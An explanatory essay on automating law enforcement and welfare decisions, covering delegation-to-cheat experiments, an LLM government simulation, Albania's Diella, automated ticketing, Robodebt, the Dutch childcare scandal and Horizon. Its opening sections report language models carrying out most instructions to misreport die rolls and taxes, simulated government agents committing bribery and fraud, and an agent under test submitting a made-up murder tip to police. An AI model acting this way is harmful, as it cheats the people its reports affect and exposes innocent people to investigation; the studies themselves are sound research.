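In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned between one and six cents for each, depending on the number reported. Among those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program:

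| How participants instructed the program | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating more comfortable because people can turn it towards profit and leave the details to the machine, without having to spell out a lie such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". The 15% looks especially low because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, but the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead.

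In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. In the die-roll task, there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people. But GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 carried out about 95% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while people carried out only about 25–40%, even though they lost money by refusing.

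The models also followed about 60% of such instructions in a tax version of the experiment. Participants earned money for sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the participant's own instructions, but a manager who wanted to cheat would have no reason to add one.

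Developers have since replaced those models, and newer ones may refuse more often. The results for the dial don't depend on any language model, though, because the program behind it was very simple. An official who would never order staff to accuse innocent claimants might still tell an agent to maximise recoveries. The participants were members of the public playing for cents, so the experiments don't show how many officials would do this.

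### Models playing governments

Vedanta and Kumaraguru studied models with much more authority in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, published in March 2026. In their simulation, each agent played a government institution, such as the treasury or parliament. A separate program passed messages between the agents and worked out the results of their actions.

They tested six models in three stylised systems of government. The "communist" system had central planning and a concentrated executive, the "socialist" one had a mixed economy and an elected parliament, and the "federal" one had separate branches. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the transcripts. The table shows the share of runs with at least one case of "core corruption", which includes bribery, extortion, fraud and favouritism.

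| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government mattered more than the choice of model, except where a model was corrupt in every run. Their results only weakly support this. Claude did worst in the federal system, which had separate courts and an audit office, while GPT-5 mini did worst in the communist one. Within the socialist system, the corruption rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model.

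Each percentage comes from only 8 to 12 runs, so even zero corrupt runs in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. The scoring also makes corruption look common, because one flagged passage was enough to count a whole run as corrupt, and the average run had about 156 passages. If the judge wrongly flagged one clean passage in 200, more than half of clean runs would count as corrupt.

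Vedanta and Kumaraguru compared the judge with human raters on 200 passages. People disagreed with about 18% of its flags, and it missed about 26% of the passages that people considered corrupt. The researchers therefore call their rates mildly conservative. That may be true of single passages, but not necessarily of whole runs, where false alarms accumulate. Some flags may also not concern the agents' own conduct. The judge's instructions give fuel smugglers bribing transport officers as an example of corruption, which could be an event in the story that no agent chose.

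Newer models have replaced those in the simulation, and running an imaginary national economy is very different from deciding traffic tickets. So the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would abuse an enforcement job, but they are still a reason to test a model in the role before giving it any power.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

An AI agent can also corrupt enforcement from outside by feeding it false information. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Its developer, Anthropic, was testing the model by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

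Accounts of the model's instructions differ. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report, which says the instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, says that the model was told to fill in forms without submitting them, and that it submitted several by mistake because it expected another confirmation page.

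The tip went to spam, so no investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay unacceptable. They also said that a person normally reviews tips before any investigation. They haven't explained why this one went to spam, and it may have been luck.

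Unlike most people who invent a sighting, this agent had no apparent reason to harm anyone, and the threat of prosecution can't deter a model. Tax and benefit agencies also use tips from the public to choose cases, so a badly supervised agent that filled in their forms could put many innocent people under investigation. A human reviewer might not catch the invented tips, since they can be as plausible as real ones.

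### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has called his country "a country of cousins", where fair dealing is difficult because everybody knows somebody. In September 2025 he appointed a chatbot called Diella as minister for public procurement. He promised that government tenders would be completely free of corruption, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026). He argued that software has no friends or relatives to favour, which is the usual argument for automating both procurement and enforcement.

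The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and still runs it. In December 2025 prosecutors put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest. The prosecutors suspect AKSHI's leaders of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes.

24-ore's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that kidnappers seized a technology businessman in August 2025. He said they threatened to kill him unless he withdrew complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect the same group organised the kidnapping. Authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets, but no court has convicted the suspects.

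Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anyone has used the system for wrongdoing, according to El País Uruguay's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The investigation still undermines Rama's argument. Diella may have no relatives to favour, but the people who run the agency that maintains it do. The agency can change Diella's settings, and its leaders are suspected of the offence Diella was supposed to prevent.

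Diella probably did not have much power to misuse. Rama said at the start that he was not delegating final decisions to it. In January 2026 its practical work was helping people apply for public services online, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*. This removed opportunities to bribe officials for faster documents, much as electronic filing in Tajikistan removed a meeting with a tax official.

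Diella's role in tenders was still unclear by September 2026, according to an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, reported by El País Uruguay. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and its managers had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. The government had never named a person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court to decide who is.

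## What changes when officials lose discretion?

Official rules are written in general terms, so somebody has to decide how they apply to a particular person. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public make policy as well as carry it out. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) quotes his view that policy is "actually made in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers". These workers have too little time to apply every rule in full, and the rules leave room for judgement, so they develop routines for whom to check and what to overlook.

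If the speed limit is 50 but officers ignore anyone driving below 60, the effective limit is 60, although no legislature chose it. Lipsky calls an agency that works this way a street-level bureaucracy.

### From the front line to the software

Bovens and Zouridis describe how Dutch student grants went from wide official discretion to almost none. Grant officers originally knew many of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They decided who was gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how much each student got. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that he could pay for his own education.

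Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Each automated step required officials to standardise the step before it, because a program can only fill in a standard letter if the possible decisions fall into fixed categories. By the early 1980s, officers mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A detailed law in 1986 removed that role, after which a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

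Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning. If the officer issued a fine and the driver didn't pay, a prosecutor and then a judge could consider why he had been speeding and whether he had endangered anyone. After 1990, cameras recorded most offences and a central agency's computers sent out fixed fines. Prosecutors could previously reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing, but the new law didn't allow this.

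Bovens and Zouridis use the term "system-level bureaucracy" for an agency in which software designers, not front-line officials, settle how individual cases are decided. The designers have discretion too, because they must define vague terms and decide which databases to connect. In one case, designers programming the rules on students' travel expenses chose an interpretation that a court later rejected. Their interpretation affected everyone the software assessed, whereas a grant officer who misread the rule would have affected only the students whose cases he handled.

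*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that by 2014 computers were making 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions. They also decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. The tax decision sets a person's official income, which other agencies use for means-tested payments. A programmer's choice about what counts as income can therefore affect a benefit that a different agency pays, and the staff there may have no power to change it.

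Jorna and Wagenaar, cited by Zouridis and colleagues, found that officials in automated agencies still had room for interpretation, but that it had become hidden. An official who can't override a program may still choose what to type into it, much as Mexico City's technicians chose which car to test.

Partial automation may also combine the weaknesses of human and automated decision-making. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson in which software improved the legal quality of decisions when it covered the whole task. Most of the errors occurred where it covered only part of the task and officials relied on it too heavily.

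### What Dutch inspectors said

In *Automation and discretion*, De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) tested whether software makes officials feel less free and changes how they enforce rules. In autumn 2018 they surveyed inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority, who visit places such as restaurants, farms and slaughterhouses. Of 1,153 inspectors, 549 completed the questionnaire.

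Only 82 of the inspectors in the study used INSPECT, a new system that turned an inspector's observations into a verdict, which could include a fine. An inspector who disagreed needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. Inspectors who used INSPECT reported less freedom than the others, by around half a point on a ten-point scale. They also put slightly more emphasis on applying rules strictly and on the views of other people, such as fellow inspectors. They were no less likely to explain the rules to businesses or consider mitigating circumstances.

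These differences are small, and only the one for strictness is statistically significant at the 5% level. After controlling for other factors, inspectors who felt less free were no stricter, so a loss of perceived freedom doesn't explain the stricter style. Inspectors weren't randomly assigned to use INSPECT, so those who used it may have differed from the others in ways the survey didn't measure. A longer test became impossible in April 2019, when the minister stopped the project because of its cost and poor management.

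The survey gives modest support to the idea that software narrows discretion. It can't test the strongest form of Bovens and Zouridis's claim, because INSPECT still relied on a person to visit the business and decide what to record, and a fully automated agency would have no front-line officials to survey.

*Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles, suggests that using software to guide or replace officials' judgement can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. This fits the old Dutch grants office, where a program would have ended the lower grants for girls but also the phone calls to ask how a student was doing.

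### Choices the law leaves to programmers

Programmers can automate the same speed limit in different ways, even though the rule seems to require only comparing two numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and John Nelson tested this by asking 52 programmers to write software that issued speeding tickets. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that each programmer worked alone with the same speed data from an hour-long commute. Some of the programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

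A made-up trip shows how programs can produce such different results. The limit is 50 mph, and a sensor reads the car's speed once a second. The driver drives at 52 mph for a minute, slows to 49 for two seconds, then speeds up to 56 for 40 seconds.

| Programmer's rule | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above 50 | 100 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above 50 | 2 |
| One for the whole trip | 1 |
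| One for each unbroken stretch more than 5 mph over the limit | 1 |
| One for each unbroken stretch more than 10 mph over the limit | 0 |

At $100 a ticket, the driver owes anywhere from nothing to $10,000, depending on the program. A law that says only "do not exceed 50" doesn't settle which program is correct. Lawmakers could ignore the question because a police officer who stopped a driver would normally write one ticket.

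The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task. Some had to implement the letter of the law, while others worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The letter-of-the-law programs issued far more tickets than a police officer probably would. The data included stretches where the driver had set cruise control to the limit but hills pushed the car slightly over it.

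The students' lack of legal training and the different instructions they received probably explain part of the spread. Many of these choices also don't arise with an ordinary roadside camera, which usually catches a passing car only once. They would matter more if authorities began issuing tickets from the data that cars continuously record about themselves.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under the programs they had written. All said no except one, who would agree if she could add a secret exception for herself. A driver ticketed by her program would have no way to tell that the exception existed.

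Even experienced coders can translate the same law into different rules. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which three experienced coders separately translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into formal logic. They agreed exactly on at most 10% of the terms and on none of the rules. Counting different wording with the same meaning as a match raised agreement to only about half of the terms and 3% of the rules. Different rules can often lead to the same result, so this doesn't mean the coders would have decided 97% of cases differently.

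But different readings of a law can change important results. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied competing readings of Italy's electoral law to the votes cast in 2022. The elected deputies differed between readings, and one reading reproduced the official result, according to the summary in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026).

A legislature can reduce programmers' freedom to interpret the law by publishing a specification, as the ticket researchers recommended. The legislature would have to state, for example, that speeding readings less than a minute apart count as one offence. Otherwise the programmer must decide, and may not realise that the choice is a legal one.

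### Mercy, knowledge and favouritism

An officer who stops a speeding car and finds a woman in labour can escort it to hospital, but a camera records only the speed. The driver may be able to explain later, but that helps only if the law recognises the emergency and somebody reads the appeal.

Officials can also know things that aren't in a database. Dutch grant officers estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and Senegal's tax inspectors found more evasion than a risk score did. But such knowledge is hard to separate from prejudice. The student who arrived by car might have been richer than his form suggested, or he might have borrowed the car. The official based his decision on what he happened to see from a window, so an equally well-off student who came by bus would have kept the grant.

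An officer's power to show mercy is also open to abuse. Bovens and Zouridis say that Dutch officers chose between a warning and a ticket partly by the impression a driver made. This may have helped them predict who would slow down in future, but it also rewarded drivers who knew how to talk to the police. An officer who lets off a friend can call the favour mercy, and his superiors will struggle to prove otherwise.

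A numerical example helps to compare the mistakes made under each approach. Suppose cameras record 10,000 speeding offences, and 100 of the drivers deserve to be let off because of an emergency or a hidden sign. If officials decide whom to fine, they let off 80% of these drivers, but also 5% of the others out of friendship, prejudice or carelessness. If the computer instead fines everyone and officials hear appeals, 60 of the deserving drivers appeal, along with 500 of the others.

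| | Deserving drivers fined | Other drivers let off |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fines everyone | 100 | 0 |
| Officials judge every case | 20 | 495 |
| Computer fines everyone, officials hear appeals | 52 | 25 |

Officials make more mistakes than the computer, but most of their mistakes help the driver. If fining a driver who deserves to be let off is about six times as bad as letting off one who doesn't, having officials judge every case works about as well as leaving every case to the computer, and the appeals system works better than either. Having officials judge every case would be the best arrangement only if a wrongful fine were about 15 times as bad as wrongly letting a driver off.

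The result depends heavily on who appeals. If only 10 of the 100 deserving drivers appealed, the computer would still fine 92 of the 100. People who are ill, poor or bad with forms may need mercy most and be least able to ask for it in writing, while an officer at the roadside can see that something is wrong without being asked. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when it produces an unjust result, and citizen panels to point out recurring problems. The panels could help people who never appeal, because a fault they find can be corrected for everyone.

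### When every offence brings a penalty

Full enforcement can change the effect of a law without changing its text. Suppose the fine for slight speeding is $200 and the police catch one offence in 100. A commuter who drives slightly too fast on 20 trips a year can expect a ticket about once every five years, an average cost of $40 a year. If cameras catch every offence, she gets 20 tickets and owes $4,000 a year for the same driving.

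Penalties that build up change even more. Suppose a driver loses her licence after four tickets within three years. The commuter has about a 0.3% chance of losing hers in a given three-year period under the police, but the cameras take about ten weeks to reach that limit, even though she is an ordinary driver and legislators meant the rule for persistently dangerous ones.

The commuter would presumably slow down after her first ticket. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020), a study of Czech speed-camera records covering more than a million cars, found that receiving a ticket reduced re-offending by 70%. If her offences fell by the same proportion, from 20 a year to six, she would still owe $1,200 a year and lose her licence about six months after the first ticket.

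Higher fines had only a limited effect in that study, which suggests that an authority that catches far more offences could reduce the fine and keep much of the deterrence. To keep the commuter's average cost at $40 for 20 offences, the fine would have to fall to $2. Dušek and Traxler's results don't show that a $2 fine would work, because the lower fines they studied were still real penalties. A rich driver might treat $2 as the price of driving fast, so a legislature might prefer small fines for slight speeding and much larger ones for dangerous speeds.

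Legislatures may also pass strict laws because they don't expect full enforcement. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, gives the example of a motorway in suburban Maryland with a posted limit of 55 mph, where a driver who obeyed it would risk being hit from behind. He suggests that strict laws with limited enforcement might be called "optimal hypocrisy". The strict rule satisfies the activists who wanted it, and lax enforcement makes it tolerable for everyone else, but a camera set to 55 would end this compromise.

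But partial enforcement may just reflect a shortage of police. If legislators meant drivers to obey the 55 mph limit but could never afford to enforce it, cameras do what they intended. Lax enforcement also benefits some drivers more than others, because officers choose whom to stop. Full enforcement would at least make a bad limit unpopular with everyone, including people with enough influence to get it changed.

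A legislature can respond by raising the limit, reducing the penalty or writing a tolerance into the law. If it does nothing, the operator will probably choose a tolerance, as Chicago did with its speeding margin. *Inside Baseball* (2026) found a similar choice in sport, a deliberate gap between a clear written rule and what baseball's automated system for judging pitches enforces.

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, propose that when an authority automates one stage of enforcement, it should deliberately preserve some of the old inefficiency by keeping or adding human involvement at another. They also warn that automating one stage creates pressure to automate the next, because cameras can detect more offences than people can review. Under their principle, a city with fully automatic detection would keep people in charge of deciding guilt,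 even if this limited the number of tickets.

Limiting the number of human reviewers avoids having to write down in advance every circumstance that deserves leniency, but it doesn't ensure that the right people escape penalties. If staff can process only 1,000 of 10,000 offences, somebody must choose which 1,000, and that person can take bribes or help friends. A published speeding tolerance of 5 mph would spare most minor offenders without giving officials that choice. Human review seems better suited to circumstances that a general rule can't anticipate.

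Hartzog and colleagues also argue that breaking the law is sometimes necessary for social change, and cite Martin Luther King and Gandhi. This is a weaker objection to cameras than to technology that makes an offence impossible. Protesters can still break a law when they know they will be punished, and some accept punishment openly to draw attention to an injustice. They can't do this if a machine prevents the offence. According to Robohub, Hartzog considers perfect prevention more of a problem than perfect enforcement.

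### Officials who refuse

A ruler who wants to punish opponents through the tax or benefit system needs people to do it. Suppose he orders a welfare agency to stop payments to 10,000 people who signed a petition against him, and 200 officials each handle 50 cases. If 30% of the officials obey, 3,000 people lose their benefits. The other 140 officials know about the order and can warn the victims, tell a journalist or testify in court.

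If software makes the payments, the ruler can stop all 10,000 with one change to its settings. He might need only three people: a programmer, someone to approve the change and a manager to keep quiet about it. If each is as likely to obey as the officials were, three people chosen at random would all obey less than 3% of the time, but the ruler can choose whom to ask. Among 20 staff who could do the work, about six would be willing, which is more than the three he needs.

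The 30% is in line with how often people obeyed instructions to cheat in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, where language models nearly always obeyed. The people were playing for small sums and had no career to protect, so real officials may be more obedient. The number of people the ruler needs matters more, because a whole agency is much harder to fill with loyal staff than a small technical team.

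Hartzog and colleagues recommend that law enforcement "preserve ethical actors, inefficiency and all". A program is neither helped nor harmed by the law it applies, and it can't object that a lawful order has become unjust. A designer could program it to reject certain orders, but whoever controls the software could remove the restriction.

#### Why refusal may not be enough

One reply is that officials usually obey, especially when they could lose their jobs. In the example, the ruler could transfer all the cases to the 60 obedient officials, giving them about 167 each instead of 50. The refusals would delay the order but not stop it. An agency can also make obedience easier by dividing the work into routine steps, so that one person draws up a list and another processes it without knowing what it is for. In Michigan, the unemployment agency kept issuing false fraud findings for more than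 a year after judges began to reject them.

Officials who refuse orders can also protect injustice. Officials in the American South who resisted desegregation were refusing orders they considered wrong. A Dutch grant officer who believed that girls needed less money could have quietly ignored an instruction to treat them equally. Tax inspectors in Senegal did not carry out many of the audits that the risk score selected, and some of them may have been protecting firms. An elected government needs to overcome this kind of resistance for its reforms to reach the public.

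It is hard to protect only the good refusals. Officials could have a right to refuse clearly illegal orders, but they would disagree about which orders qualify. A ruler can also change the law before giving the order.

Software can also restrain rulers if changes to it are public and open to challenge. An informal instruction to 200 officials may leave no written record, but anyone who compared the old and new versions of a published program could see an added line that excludes petitioners. A court could then rule on the whole policy at once, whereas with human officials it might have to examine thousands of decisions, each justified differently. When the Dutch court rejected the designers' reading of the travel rules, its decision could help every student in the system because that reading affected all of them.

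Bovens and Zouridis recommend publishing agencies' decision trees online and letting parliament check how designers have translated its laws into software. This would also expose honest mistakes and bad interpretations. But publication restrains a ruler only if the agency runs the program it publishes and a court or parliament can block changes to it. He could also leave the program unchanged and add petitioners to a secret list of suspected fraudsters that the program already uses.

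In a country with independent courts, public software is a stronger check than refusal by officials, because it can stop an unlawful policy everywhere without anyone having to risk a career. It is weaker where the ruler controls the courts or can keep changes to the software secret. Officials can still refuse there, but at greater personal risk.

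## Who answers for a wrongful automated penalty?

When a police officer fines the wrong driver, the driver knows who made the mistake, but an automated penalty is the work of several people. Suppose a camera misreads a plate and the fine goes to the wrong vehicle owner. The legislature made registered owners liable without proof of who was driving. The supplier delivered the 97% accuracy it promised. The agency hired reviewers to catch the other 3%, and the reviewer had a few seconds for each picture. All of them can say that they did their jobs and that the owner could have appealed.

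Bello y Villarino explains in *A Tale of Two Automated States* that in continental European legal systems, the public body answers for its decisions, whichever employee or machine made them. He adds that these systems' rules on proof, and their deference to the state, could make it harder to question how a machine reached its decision.

Knowing which body to sue doesn't help much if a person can't show that the decision was wrong. An authority that accuses someone of wrongdoing normally has to prove it. But if the law or the agency presumes that the automated system is right, the accused has to prove it wrong, usually without seeing its records. Anyone who doesn't contest the accusation loses, as in Michigan's unemployment system.

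### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme reversed the burden of proof for hundreds of thousands of people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated it for ten months. The commission explains how the scheme worked in its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had long compared the earnings that recipients reported with the earnings that employers reported to the tax office. It treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate, and each year it picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay information.

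Robodebt kept the income comparison but dropped most of the investigation. It began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, when the department started sending 20,000 notices a week. Each notice told the recipient to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't respond, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole financial year. It then calculated the benefit they should have received each fortnight, and the department demanded the difference, often with a 10% penalty.

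The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging could create a debt the person did not owe. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the rest of the year. While out of work, she claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight and truthfully reports no income. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, and the software spreads it evenly across 26 fortnights.

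| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each of the first 13 fortnights | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Income in each of the last 13 fortnights | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of the last 13 fortnights | $500 | $50 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $5,850 |

With the penalty, she owes $6,435. Her reports, the employer's total and the division were all correct, so an official who checked any of them would have found nothing wrong. Someone would find the mistake only by asking when she earned the money. If the employer had given the dates of her job, the software would have put all her pay in the first half of the year and found no debt.

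Averaging income is accurate only for people with steady pay, which few recipients had. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* cites government data showing that under 3% of people on youth payments and around 5% of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over a financial year. Of the people whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

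Recipients were supposed to correct such mistakes themselves. The debts went back about five years, but the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. Letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The department left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some people logged on and confirmed the yearly total, which was correct, without any warning that the software would use it to calculate a debt. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

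#### The ignored legal advice

Before the scheme began, officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, sought advice on the plan. They received it in November 2014, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The department's lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the legislation, and its policy staff advised that it was not.

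In February 2015 the Department of Human Services told ministers that the Robodebt plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal which stated that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention income averaging, and it falsely claimed that the department's way of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

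By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was examining the scheme. Social Services then obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, which supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 document. They said the scheme had since changed to let people correct the figures, but the plan had included this from the start. In April the Ombudsman reported that he was satisfied with the scheme's rules.

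Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, although the Ombudsman had relied on the departments' own assurances. Several members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The Department of Human Services corrected those individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish them. In August 2018 outside solicitors sent Social Services a draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the advice finalised and never acted on it.

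Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged figures could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November, five years after the first legal advice, the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

#### What it cost, and who answered for it

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. It also settled a class action for $112 million, which covered interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre. The victims' lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024, after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and the parties agreed on a larger one.

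The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average compensation is around $3,800. People who chose a fixed payment should get it by March 2027, while payments based on individual assessments won't start until mid-2028.

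SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The refunds and both settlements come to about $1.4 billion, so the larger figure probably includes cancelled debts, many of which people never owed.

Taxpayers bore these costs. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and its findings would give victims no remedy, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. The anti-corruption commission opened an investigation in April 2025.

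The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were helping to prepare the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report found that the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. The Commission did not send either case to prosecutors because key admissions made to it are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

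Both findings are about deceiving other officials. In a separate disciplinary inquiry, the Australian Public Service Commission found in September 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had breached the service's code of conduct over Robodebt. They included two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Some of those still serving were fined or demoted.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

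In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as possible fraudsters and made some of them repay tens of thousands of euros in childcare allowance. People lost homes and jobs, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The tax authority's algorithm was only one of three causes, though the affair is often described as an algorithm scandal.

The authority used a machine-learning model, trained on correct and incorrect applications, to give each application a risk score. According to Giest and Klievink (2022), in *More than a digital system*, staff then examined the 100 applications with the highest scores. Because risk was relative, they would have examined 100 applications even if every applicant had been honest. Staff couldn't see which factors had produced a score, so they couldn't judge whether it made sense. The Dutch Data Protection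 Authority found that one of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and called this discriminatory.

The authority read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole allowance if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs, so a small mistake could be ruinous. Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the allowance covers €10,000 and she pays €2,000, but she has receipts for only €1,800 of her share. The missing €200 is 1.7% of the costs, so a proportionate rule would reclaim the same percentage of the allowance, about €167. The authority would reclaim all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted this reading until October 2019. A parent would have owed the same €10,000 if her missing receipts had been discovered without the risk score.

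One team of officials looked for organised fraud and another decided on each family's allowance. Officially, the fraud team had no say over individual payments, but once it had flagged a case, the other team assumed fraud and expected the parents to disprove it. One official told the parliamentary inquiry that staff then searched "very deeply", and a family could lose its whole allowance over even a missing receipt for a small sum. Managers believed that the two teams were still separate and did not notice the change. Officials also disagreed about whether the model was meant to identify fraudulent parents, find the people organising the fraud, or help prioritise files.

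Giest and Klievink conclude that staff formally kept their discretion but felt they had hardly any. Strong political pressure to find fraud discouraged them from questioning a high score. A better model might have selected different families, but those families would have faced the same presumption of fraud and the same law.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Since 2000, English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Before then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the prosecution to show that a computer was operating properly before using a document the computer had produced, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* explains.

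The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. In 1999 it introduced Horizon, an accounting system for its branches, and the next year it began prosecuting the subpostmasters who ran them for shortfalls that appeared in Horizon's accounts. It could bring these cases itself, as a private prosecutor. Courts convicted more than 700 people between 2000 and 2015. Many of the shortfalls came from faults in the software.

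Subpostmasters who said Horizon was wrong had to produce evidence, but the Post Office held that evidence. It knew of bugs that subpostmasters couldn't see and did not disclose them. Solicitors Journal cites the lawyer Paul Marshall, who traces the change in the law to a false belief that most computer errors are obvious to the user.

The presumption also misleads when a computer is reliable. Suppose the software invents a serious shortfall in one of every 10,000 sets of accounts, so it is right 99.99% of the time. If 10,000 branches each produce monthly accounts, 12 of the 120,000 sets produced each year will contain a false shortfall. If 12 subpostmasters a year also steal, half of the people accused are innocent. A court needs to know how often the software is right when it reports a shortfall, and its accuracy on ordinary accounts doesn't show this.

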